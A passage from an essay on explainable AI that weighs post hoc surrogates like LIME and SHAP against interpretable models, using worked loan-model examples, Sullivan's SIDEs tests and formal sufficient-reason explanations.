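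Fleisher uses Potochnik's example of vampire bats to illustrate focusing on one causal pattern. The bats feed hungry neighbours with blood from their own hunt, and biologists model this as a repeated game between two bats in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Sexual reproduction and population size do affect how traits spread, but the biologists leave them out to highlight the long-run benefit of returning favours. LIME focuses in a similar way because it uses only inputs similar to the real one. Fleisher argues that this suits applicants, who can make a small change to their income more easily than an enormous change to their existing loans.

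Fleisher doesn't resolve a tension between two reasons for setting a factor to zero. A modeller may do it to flag that the factor makes no difference, or to focus on something else while knowing that the factor does make a difference. The biologist who built the bat model can say which reason applies to each zero, but a reader of LIME scores cannot.

The small lending model from earlier shows what can slip past all three signs. It approves a loan when income is sufficient ($x_1$) and either debt is low ($x_2$) or the postcode is favoured ($x_3$). Suppose an applicant has all three. A very narrow neighbourhood contains this applicant and the three variants with one feature switched off. The model refuses the variant without sufficient income and approves the others, so the best linear fit is

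$$g(x)=1\cdot x_1+0\cdot x_2+0\cdot x_3$$

This explanation matches the model on all four cases. It is simple, sets two features to zero, and focuses on small changes. It also hides the model's use of postcodes, which would matter a great deal if postcodes tracked race. For someone with sufficient income but high debt and an unfavoured postcode, the explanation predicts approval, but the model refuses.

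Fleisher calls the signs defeasible, meaning that other evidence can outweigh them, and wants them only alongside the usual marks of a successful scientific model, such as accurate predictions. In this example the predictions are perfect within the neighbourhood. Two of the bail explanations that Lakkaraju and Bastani built did well on a wider test and were simple too, yet they left out the race and gender that the model used. A reader can find all three signs by looking at the explanation alone. Whether the zeroed features really make no difference is a fact about the black-box model, and only a comparison with that model can establish it. (Sullivan makes a related complaint, that aiming at an ideal is not the same as meeting it.)

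### Surrogates as toy models

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends surrogates without treating them as idealizations. Páez compares short decision trees and rule lists to toy models, which are extremely simple models, such as Schelling's model of segregation, that scientists use to get an elementary grasp of a subject.

Páez argues that a surrogate is not a Galilean idealization, because nobody expects to remove its distortions later. Restoring all the detail would turn it back into the black-box model. It is also not a minimalist idealization, because that would require finding the one true set of difference-makers, and the methods for building surrogates can produce many equally accurate ones that use different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

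The argument from the Rashomon effect seems to conclude too much. Many surrogates may match a black-box model equally well, so we cannot use fidelity to identify the right one. But there can still be a right answer about what the model uses, because the model is fixed mathematics, and anyone who can run it can change one feature and see whether the output changes. Páez also doesn't consider multiple-model idealization, which allows several incompatible surrogates.

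Páez argues that a surrogate is valuable if it helps people understand a model as a whole, as a person might understand the New York subway. On this view, someone understands the model if they can correctly work out what it would do in other cases. The surrogate has to come reasonably close to the model's performance, and user studies have to confirm that people can follow it.

The main example is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest, which combines the results of many trees. The forest classifies patients as being at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes based on their prescriptions, demographics and diagnosis codes. The extracted tree performs worse than the forest, but a patient can follow its branches and see, for instance, that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking affects the classification. Páez thinks patients benefit most from the tree because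 they can change their habits accordingly.

A patient who does that is using the tree to learn about diabetes, but the tree can at best explain the forest. Páez acknowledges that surrogates don't supply causal knowledge of the world and regards them as an initial step towards it. The performance test also depends on truth, because if the tree branches on a feature that the forest ignores, people who rely on the tree will predict wrongly as soon as that feature changes on its own. So I doubt that usefulness can replace faithfulness, though testing for usefulness is a practical way to check for faithfulness.

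Páez has much less confidence in local methods. Repeating the random sampling can change the explanation. Adding a constant to the input data, a common preparatory step that doesn't affect a model's performance, makes several methods attribute the prediction to the wrong features. Researchers have also changed the explanation for an image without changing the prediction, by altering the image too slightly for anyone to notice. In a heatmap for a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, even the hottest area contained both useful and useless information, and doctors had to decide for themselves what the network had found there.

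Better engineering might fix some of these faults, but Páez also objects in principle. People who change one input at a time collect scattered correlations, and without an overall picture of the model they have no basis for extending them to other cases. The two philosophical defences therefore conflict, since Fleisher defends LIME as an idealization, while Páez distrusts LIME and denies that surrogates are idealizations.

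Páez and Rudin do agree that the word "explanation" is harmful. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" because philosophers of science usually require explanations to be true, and surrogate models are never entirely true. Rudin would call most after-the-fact explanations "summaries of predictions". A new label wouldn't make them more accurate, but a loan applicant who receives a "summary of the lender's predictions" is less likely to mistake it for the reason the lender refused their application.

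### Where the comparison with science breaks down

A physicist can calculate how inaccurate the ideal gas law will be at a given pressure. A developer can use LIME's measure of how well its linear model fits the samples around one input, but an applicant who receives only a list of reasons isn't told where those reasons stop applying. Scientists have also tested the gas law against measurements for centuries, whereas LIME fits a new model for every applicant, and nobody will ever test most of those models.

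Fleisher answers lingering doubts by arguing that people also know bats and subatomic particles only through imperfect models, so explanations of AI are in roughly the same position. But a surrogate is much easier to test because it describes a model rather than nature. A developer can run a network on any input as often as they like, while nobody can rerun the evolution of bats with a single factor changed. Failing to check an explanation of AI is therefore harder to excuse than failing to check a theory about bats.

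Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, take the comparison literally and explore what it would mean to build a scientific theory of a black-box model that people could use to answer many different questions about it. They draw on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who requires only that a theory get the observable facts right. For a black-box model, those facts include its output on any input someone might try. This standard is stricter than agreement on the cases that happen to occur, and it would rule out a surrogate that uses the wrong one of two correlated features.

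Explanations of AI are at a disadvantage in another respect, because the gas law applies to every thin gas, while a trained network is a single artefact made for a single task. For this reason, Páez objects to treating a description of a network's weights as a set of scientific laws. Training can also produce any of a very large number of networks with similar accuracy, so a lender that retrains its model can't assume that last year's explanations still hold.

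The biggest difference is that physicists are stuck with nature, while a lender can choose a different model.

### Interpretable models as the alternative

Rudin advises building an interpretable model from the start, one whose form is restricted so that people can follow it. Depending on the subject, the restriction might be a short list of rules, a scorecard that adds up whole-number points, or a requirement that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. Rudin calls the common assumption that such restrictions reduce accuracy a myth, at least where the data consist of meaningful features such as age, income and past arrests.

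The best-known example concerns defendants in Broward County, Florida. A program called CORELS searched for the best short list of rules for predicting whether someone would be arrested within two years, and found this one:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
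- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires are also prone to mistakes. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. However, Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a simple public rule can match the accuracy of a complicated secret one, but it provides little evidence about whether simple rules can match a neural network.

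When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models, finding faults in the data and trying again. Páez describes a bail study of 165,000 cases in which rules using only a defendant's age and record of missed court dates did as well as random forests with 64 features. The same method was competitive in 22 other kinds of decision.

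Páez presents those bail rules and a rule list for predicting strokes as examples of toy surrogates. But their makers fitted both to records of what happened to people, not to a black-box model's outputs. That makes them interpretable models in Rudin's sense, so they are better evidence for replacing black-box models than for explaining them.

Interpretable models take more work. Finding the best short rule list is computationally hard in the worst case, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition and that some high-stakes decision might require a black-box model, but reports never having come across such a decision.

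Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no black-box model should be used where an interpretable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model, who would have to show that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. It predicts that black-box models would then rarely if ever qualify. I think that version comes close to a ban, because it is extremely difficult to prove that no such model exists. Rudin also offers a weaker rule, under which organizations that introduce a black-box model must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This rule is hard to object to, because it only obliges a company to find out what it gains in exchange for the opacity.

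Fleisher would probably accept most of this. Fleisher agrees there is strong reason to prefer an interpretable model when it performs about as well as an opaque one, and defends post hoc methods for tasks where it doesn't.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent defences of post hoc explanation tend to be limited. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends it only for scientific research that uses supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, and excludes models that generate text or images. Even there, researchers must present their explanations as approximations and test them. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, also make testing the central condition. If a reliable model predicts something that scientists don't understand, LIME can suggest which features of the data to investigate. A wrong suggestion wastes time, but further research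 can show whether the features matter. Babic and colleagues had already exempted this use from their criticism, so the two sides are close to agreement on scientific research.

The disagreement is sharper where people use explanations to make decisions. Boge (2025), in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, separates an explanation's proximate aim, making some aspect of a model understandable, from its ultimate aim, which depends on the setting. The ultimate aim is to understand the world in science and to establish who is responsible in a legal dispute. In one of Boge's examples, a hiring system ranks an applicant named April last, in large part because she is a Black woman. A manager who sees an explanation that reveals this can bear responsibility for rejecting her, but would have an excuse if the explanation left it out.

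Boge suggests that the ultimate aim in medical practice may be to get patients to accept the most reliable treatment. When attendees at a conference were asked to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% death rate and a robot with a 2% death rate whose workings nobody could explain, all but one chose the human. An explanation might have changed their minds, which would have been good for them if the figures were right. But a rationalization would have persuaded them just as well, and it would be equally persuasive for a dangerous robot. Explanations can safely serve this aim only if someone has already established by other means that the robot is reliable, which is why Babic and colleagues wanted clinical trials.

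*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations can be valuable to clinicians even if they don't reproduce a model's reasoning, because they can help users understand how the system functions, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments can settle whether teams become more accurate. The claim about justification worries me more, since a plausible but false reason would also help a clinician justify a decision. Gim argues in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* that trust based on explanation requires access to the structure a model has learned, which many current methods leave largely unresolved.

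Rudin's alternative is harder to apply to large language models. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) accepts the case against post hoc methods and adds that someone who contests a LIME explanation is contesting an approximation of the model, not the model itself. But Leonelli observes that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree," and instead proposes having the language model extract the facts from, say, a claim for benefits and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts have drawn up in advance. The network does the reasoning, and a claimant can challenge a particular link in it. The language model still has to extract the facts correctly, which Leonelli identifies as the most uncertain part of the design.

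The company Guide Labs has instead tried to make a language model interpretable by design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, which can be as broad as politics or as narrow as the counting of ranked-choice ballots, and used it to label the training text. Just before the network's output they placed a layer in which each concept makes a separate contribution to the score of each candidate word. The score of a word $y$ is

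$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. LIME's sum approximates a model from outside. This sum is the last step of the model's own computation, so Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong doesn't apply to it. Madsen and colleagues also trained the model on text with words masked out. When a user masks a word to see how much it mattered, the model is therefore processing a kind of input that was common in its training.

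To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, they trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That shortfall could come from the concept layer or from the smaller amount of training, so the comparison with and without the layer better shows how much performance is lost to interpretability. They did not test models close to the size of the largest ones, although they expect the layer's share of the parameters to shrink from 4% to under 1% at that scale.

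The formula covers only the end of the process, where concepts raise the score of a word. The layers beneath, which determine how strongly each concept is present, are still those of an ordinary neural network. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They also warn that a label may be incomplete, as when a concept labelled "sports" carries hidden information about gender. The explanation's arithmetic would then be correct, but readers would still be misled about what the model had used.

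## Testing whether the right features were kept

Only a test on the black-box model can show whether an explanation left out features that mattered; Fleisher's three signs can't. Sullivan proposes three rules for such tests as part of SIDEs, a framework meant to separate successful idealizations from deceptive explanations.

### The SIDEs framework

SIDEs divides the evaluation of an explanation method into five parts, each with its own standard.

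| Part | What it covers | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for | The purpose suits the setting |
| Idealization practice | How the method simplifies, and why that is justified | The practice is well grounded and suits the purpose |
| Ideals | The values behind the practice, such as simplicity | The rules express them adequately |
| Rules | Tests that make the ideals measurable | The method passes them in an experiment |
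| User-facing explanation | What the user finally sees | It fits the purpose, and users know its limits |

The parts also have to fit together, so a method can fail even when each part looks reasonable by itself. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME to help people decide whether to trust a model, but people trust for different reasons. Sullivan points out that patients often trust a diagnosis they don't understand, while in other settings people trust a decision only once they can follow the reasoning. An explanation that reassures a patient may therefore be useless to someone who needs to follow the reasoning.

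User-facing explanations need less attention in physics, because physicists, unlike loan applicants, generally know where their simplifications depart from the truth.

This evaluation's working assumption is that LIME and SHAP attempt minimalist idealization, because researchers often describe their goal as finding out which inputs caused a decision. The ideals are therefore simplicity and isolating difference-makers. Much of SIDEs consists of questions for researchers to ask themselves, which a developer could answer generously. The rules are harder to get around because a method either passes or fails them, and Sullivan sees the most need for new work on these rules.

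### Map, elimination and prob

Let $f$ be the black-box model and $g$ the surrogate. The map rule requires them to give the same output for every input:

$$\forall x\quad f(x)=g(x)$$

Existing methods fall well short of perfect fidelity. In a 2019 comparison by Himabindu Lakkaraju and three co-authors, which Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the model about 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. A surrogate that matched the model on every conceivable input would have to respond to the same features, since changing any feature would affect both alike. But researchers normally check agreement only on inputs that occur in their data, where a surrogate can agree with the model while relying on the wrong feature.

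The elimination rule looks at the features directly. Let $X$ be the full set of features of one input, and let $I_g$ be the ones the explanation treats as irrelevant. The rule requires that

$$\forall Y\subseteq I_g\quad f(X\setminus Y)=f(X)$$

An explanation passes the elimination test if removing any or all of the supposedly irrelevant features leaves the decision unchanged. This resembles Strevens's test for difference-makers. The elimination test applies to one decision at a time, so an explanation method can pass for one applicant and fail for another.

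The prob rule relaxes either of these. It requires only that the chosen rule hold with a probability above some threshold $t$:

$$P(\text{rule holds})>t$$

Sullivan thinks this may suit a developer looking for bugs or bias, but not a person who wants the actual reason for a decision. The rule also needs a source of chance, because a trained classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input. The probability has to come from randomly drawing inputs or randomly filling in the removed features.

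### The rules applied to a loan

The small lending model approves an applicant who has sufficient income and either low debt or a favoured postcode. Suppose an applicant has all three, and that across all applicants the features are independent and each is present half the time. The average output is then 3/8, or 0.375. It rises to 3/4 once sufficient income is known, to 1/2 once low debt or a favoured postcode (or both) is known, and to 1 once income and either of the others are known. Putting these averages into the SHAP formula gives

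$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac38\right)+\tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac{11}{24}\approx0.458$$

$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac38\right)+\tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac13(1-1)=\tfrac1{12}\approx0.083$$

The three scores add up to 0.625, which takes the average of 0.375 to the actual output of 1.

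Given these numbers, a busy lender might report that income decided the case. The table compares that explanation with two others. Removing a feature here means switching it to "no".

| Explanation: approve if the applicant has | Agreement with the model | Features left out | Passes elimination for this applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient income | 7 of 8 inputs | debt, postcode | no |
| sufficient income and low debt | 7 of 8 inputs | postcode | yes |
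| sufficient income and a favoured postcode | 7 of 8 inputs | debt | yes |

All three explanations get one input wrong, so each has a fidelity of 87.5%, slightly better than the best method in the 2019 comparison. Only the elimination test distinguishes them. Removing debt alone or postcode alone leaves the approval in place, but removing both reverses it, so the explanation "income" fails the test. A tester who removed only one feature at a time would have missed this failure.

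But elimination doesn't determine which reason to give. Income and low debt together are enough for approval, as are income and a favoured postcode, and neither pair is enough if either feature is removed. A lender can therefore pass the test by reporting income and debt without mentioning postcode.

SHAP cannot produce either pair because it gives debt and postcode the same score, so any cut-off that drops one also drops the other. Keeping all three features would pass elimination, but so would keeping every feature of any model, and such an explanation doesn't single out any features. The equal scores correctly reflect that debt and postcode are interchangeable here, but they don't show that the applicant needed one of them.

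What is enough to produce a decision can also differ from what would undo it if removed. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) study this in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, using simulated cars that crash into obstacles. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the accident. Removing obstacle 3 didn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough, but removing 1 and 3 together did.

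In the loan example, the applicant would lose the approval if their income were no longer sufficient, or if they lost both low debt and the favoured postcode. "Income" is therefore a good answer when an applicant asks what they must not lose, but a bad one when they ask what got them the loan.

### What it means to remove a feature

Yaacov and colleagues could take an obstacle off the track, but most features can't be removed. An applicant always has an age, and greying out part of a photograph replaces it with a grey patch that the network still processes.

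In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show how much the choice of filler can matter. They searched a photograph of an ibex for a minimal set of pixels that a network would still classify as "ibex" with the rest covered. With each of four fillers, the set they found contained no pixels from the animal. Across three networks and three image collections, no filler was consistently the best.

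Their alternative leaves the image unchanged and switches off the parts of the network that respond to the region that would otherwise be hidden. This produced a set of pixels that did overlap with the ibex. The overlap is reassuring but doesn't prove the explanation right, because a network may have learned to recognise ibexes by their surroundings.

A better test was to paste the chosen pixels onto other backgrounds and check whether the answer stayed the same. The new method usually did better than the fillers. But at the strictest confidence setting, with photographs of other things as backgrounds, the answer stayed the same only about 20% of the time, so pixels that are enough with the rest of the image switched off are often not enough when other content surrounds them.

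Feature-deletion tests remove the features an explanation ranks highest and measure how quickly the output changes, or keep only those features and check whether the output stays the same. In many of these tests, the result describes the model's behaviour with one particular replacement for the removed features. If the model never saw anything like that replacement in training, the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the feature is missing.

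A stricter approach is to let the removed features take every possible value and require the decision to stay the same. This avoids having to choose filler values, but it includes combinations that never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) deals with this by collecting rules that hold without exception in the training data and ignoring inputs that break them. Under one such rule, a man whose family role is "not in family" is separated, so an explanation that already mentions his sex and family role doesn't need his marital status.

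The rules held more than 99% of the time on unseen data and made the explanations much shorter. On census data used to predict income, the average size of the smallest sufficient reason for one type of neural network fell from 7.5 features to 3.0. On the COMPAS data, it fell from 4.4 to 2.8.

Excluding impossible inputs can also change whether an explanation passes a test. Suppose no applicant has both high debt and an unfavoured postcode. Every applicant with sufficient income then gets the loan, and the explanation that failed elimination now passes, although the model hasn't changed. That seems right as long as no such applicant appears. If one does, the explanation will be wrong for them without warning, so anyone who relies on it should say which inputs they ruled out.

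### Minimal sufficient reasons

Sullivan knew of no experiment that captured elimination. Researchers in formal explainability, who use automated reasoning to prove things about trained models, had in fact been running something very close to one. They look for a minimal sufficient reason, which they call an abductive explanation. For an input $v$, this is a set $S$ of features such that

$$\forall x\quad \bigl(x_i=v_i \text{ for every } i\in S\bigr)\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(v)$$

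and no smaller set inside $S$ will do. Everything outside $S$ may take any value, so this is elimination in its strictest form, with the added demand that the explanation contain nothing superfluous.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used this definition to test LIME and Anchor, a later method from LIME's creators that explains predictions with if-then rules. They translated boosted-tree models, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, into logical constraints. For each explanation, they then used a solver to check whether any possible input had the same values for the named features but a different prediction.

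One of their animal-classification models classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation was that it had no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also had none of these, but the model classified it as an amphibian. A sufficient reason for the reptile prediction needed six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

Failures like this were the norm across the five datasets. On two of them, more than 99% of Anchor's explanations had a counterexample, and on two others more than 80% did. LIME included unnecessary features more often than Anchor, but neither tool was consistently better at avoiding false guarantees.

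Those percentages sound worse than they are, because a single counterexample is enough to fail an explanation, however rare or absurd the input. Anchor was also never meant to guarantee the prediction. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an early version that looks for rules that hold about 95% of the time. A rule can comfortably meet this probabilistic version of elimination and still fail the strict test. The study therefore shows that these explanations don't guarantee the prediction, but it doesn't show how often they would mislead someone about a realistic case.

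*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the usual way to find a sufficient reason, which is to start with all the features and try to free them one at a time. If the decision holds whatever value the freed feature takes, that feature stays free. Otherwise it goes back into the explanation.

The order in which the program tries to free features can change the explanation. For the loan applicant, trying postcode first leaves income and debt, while trying debt first leaves income and postcode. Both explanations come with a proof, but whoever chose the order, perhaps without thinking about it, has decided whether the applicant is told about postcode.

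### When SHAP credits an irrelevant feature

Researchers in this field call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. SHAP usually gives irrelevant features nonzero scores.

The lending model refuses an applicant who has sufficient income but also has high debt and an unfavoured postcode. Those last two facts guarantee refusal at any income, so income is irrelevant. The SHAP scores are about −0.292 each for debt and postcode and +0.208 for income. It isn't obvious that these scores would mislead anyone. From the positive score, the applicant would learn that income counted in their favour, which is true of the model in general, though it made no difference here.

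Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, reject that defence. In their example, the irrelevant feature scores 0.172 and the three relevant ones −0.120 each, so the largest score goes to a feature that plays no part in producing the prediction or in changing it. To see how common such problems are, they checked all 16 inputs to each of the 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features.

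| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all function-input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The middle column counts a function even if only one of its 16 inputs has the problem, so the right-hand column better indicates how often a user would run into it. But the right-hand column still gives every possible function equal weight, and trained models are not a random selection of functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones with any number of yes-or-no features, but does not establish how common the affected functions are.

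A simpler example is harder to explain away. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two features and these outputs:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is. For the input in the last row, feature 1 is therefore the only relevant feature. But the average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when feature 1 is known, and 1.25 when only feature 2 is known. The scores are

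$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

Feature 1 determines the output but gets a score of zero, and all the credit goes to a feature that has no effect. Learning feature 1 first raises the expected output by 0.25, and learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so the two effects cancel, much as the molecular forces do in nitrogen near 120 atmospheres. A user who dropped feature 1 because of its score would fail the elimination test, since changing that feature to 0 changes the output to 1.5.

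The problem comes from inputs that have nothing to do with the case. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) replace the two outputs for feature 1 = 0 with $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$. Feature 1 still scores zero, and feature 2 scores $\alpha$, which can be arbitrarily large. The problem also occurs without sudden jumps in the output. Létoffé and colleagues give a model with the same averages in which a small change in the input can never cause a large change in the output.

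They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings of the many studies that used SHAP. That seems too sweeping. SHAP measures how much each feature changes the expected output, and Lundberg and Lee's conditions don't guarantee that a high-scoring feature is part of a sufficient reason. Researchers can still use SHAP to study average effects. But the criticism does apply to anyone who uses the scores to decide which features can safely be ignored, as minimalist idealization requires.

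Their proposed repair keeps the Shapley formula but changes $v(S)$ from the average output to a value that is 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the decision and 0 if they aren't, so irrelevant features always score zero. In the two-feature model, the scores become 1 and 0. For the approved loan applicant, income scores 2/3 and debt and postcode score 1/6 each, so the ranking doesn't change in that case.

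### How SHAP does on trained models

These examples all use exact Shapley values, but the SHAP software normally estimates them, which adds more error. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the software's output with exact values for models simple enough to compute them, and even the order of the features almost never matched.

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that, on average, 47% of the input features SHAP picked out as relevant had connections of weight zero to the network's hidden layer, so they could not affect its output. This is a failure under any definition of relevance. When SHAP treats features as independent, its formula gives such features a score of exactly zero, which suggests that the error came from estimating the scores from a sample. Spiking networks are unusual, and the rate may be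 quite different for other networks.

Other evidence is more favorable to SHAP. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) lists the minimal sufficient reasons for each prediction and finds the features that occur in them most often. On two datasets, the top features from SHAP and Anchor mostly matched these, though Anchor missed them completely in more than 2,000 cases. A naive Bayes classifier adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so an additive score like SHAP's ought to describe it well.

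Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with their corrected scores on eleven datasets, measuring how similar the two rankings of the top five features were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.84 for a four-feature iris dataset, 0.37 for the census data, and zero for images of handwritten digits. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is fair for the larger datasets but not for the iris dataset.

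Disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is better. The corrected scores were also estimates, based on testing sufficiency only against the inputs that SHAP had sampled, so a set of features could pass because the sample happened to contain no counterexample. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are accurate about the data but not necessarily about the model. They accept this because an exact check would take far too long on large models.

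### The cost of an exact check

To prove that a set of features is sufficient, a program has to rule out every input that might reverse the decision. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that this query is NP-complete for neural networks, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Finding one minimal reason takes many such queries. Listing all minimal reasons is harder still, and according to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), even counting the reasons of each size is intractable for almost any interesting type of classifier.

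The solution in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* is itself an idealization. It merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, which produces a range of outputs guaranteed to contain the original network's output. If every output in that range leads to the same decision, the original network must reach that decision too. If not, the test is inconclusive, and a less simplified network may settle it. The smaller network doesn't match the original exactly, but its error can only make the test harder to pass. LIME offers no such guarantee, because its linear fit can be wrong in either direction.

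In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) also use guaranteed bounds on a network's output, in their case to discard irrelevant features without testing them in a particular order. This removes one of the arbitrary choices in the usual procedure. Because the bounds are loose, the explanation may keep features it could have dropped. To find out how many, they search for small changes to the input that reverse the decision, since a successful change proves that a feature has to stay. Their explanations were smaller than those of the leading earlier method on medium and large networks, and took less time to compute.

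These guarantees also have limits. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons according to how they behave on a bounded set of inputs, which keeps the calculation manageable, but the proof covers only that set. Larger changes to a feature's value, outside the set, may affect the output a great deal even if small changes have no effect.

### Is exact entailment too strict?

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP, judged as minimalist idealizations, are at considerable risk of failure. They don't satisfy the map condition, because they agree imperfectly with the black-box model. They might satisfy a prob version of it, but even a threshold of 0.8 may be too low to show that the named features entailed the decision. On elimination, the argument relies mainly on attacks in which researchers built models that hid their most important feature from both methods. Those attacks prove that the methods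 can fail the elimination condition. The tests on boosted trees are better evidence that LIME's explanations fail it on models that weren't built to deceive it.

But exact agreement can't be the right standard in general, because the ideal gas law would fail it too, and Sullivan treats the law as a clear success. When the output is a quantity, the standard has to allow some tolerance. Létoffé and colleagues define two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount $\delta$. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether an applicant gets the loan, needs no tolerance.

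Deciding how many exceptions to tolerate is harder. The explanation "sufficient income" matches the lending model on 87.5% of inputs. If the approved applicant's debt and postcode are filled in at random, the approval survives 75% of the time. With an 80% threshold, the explanation therefore passes the probabilistic version of map but fails the probabilistic version of elimination. A claim that a method is "80% reliable" means little unless it specifies what was varied.

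The exceptions aren't spread evenly either. They are all people with sufficient income, high debt and an unfavoured postcode, and the explanation is wrong for everyone in that group. A developer looking for bugs can accept that, because a missed case means another round of testing. But an applicant in that group doesn't benefit from the explanation being accurate for everyone else.

For decisions about individuals, it seems reasonable to require that elimination hold exactly for all inputs that could realistically occur. This is often feasible because many such decisions depend on a modest number of recorded facts. A lender whose model uses twenty yes-or-no features could run it on all 1,048,576 combinations. Ignatiev and colleagues also found that exact explanations of boosted trees generally took about as long to compute as those from LIME or Anchor.

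## What a local explanation reveals about the rest of the model

An explanation that passes the elimination test passes it for only one decision, but people usually also want to know what the model would do with a different input. An applicant who reads that low income led to a refusal expects a higher income to help next time. A doctor who sees that blood pressure raised a patient's risk score may expect the score to fall if the blood pressure does. Günther and colleagues argue that for many kinds of model, no such prediction follows from the explanation, even if it is computed exactly and entirely true of the original decision.

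### Ruling out possible models

Their framework measures an explanation by the models it rules out. It starts with a set $\mathcal F$ of all the models the recipient considers possible, which reflects whatever they already know (for example, that the model is a decision tree). The recipient then learns the output $f(x_0)$ for their own input $x_0$. The models that agree with it are

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

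The explanation $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$ narrows these down to the models for which the same explanation would have been correct:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation counts as "non-trivial" if it rules out even one model, which is a very weak requirement. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its slope is zero at almost every input. Learning that the slope is zero at $x_0$ rules out only the trees that jump exactly there. For each of those trees, there is another that jumps very slightly away from $x_0$ and gives everyone else the same output.

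Günther and colleagues therefore set a higher bar. Draw a random sample $S$ of other inputs, and list every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that it shortens the list:

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

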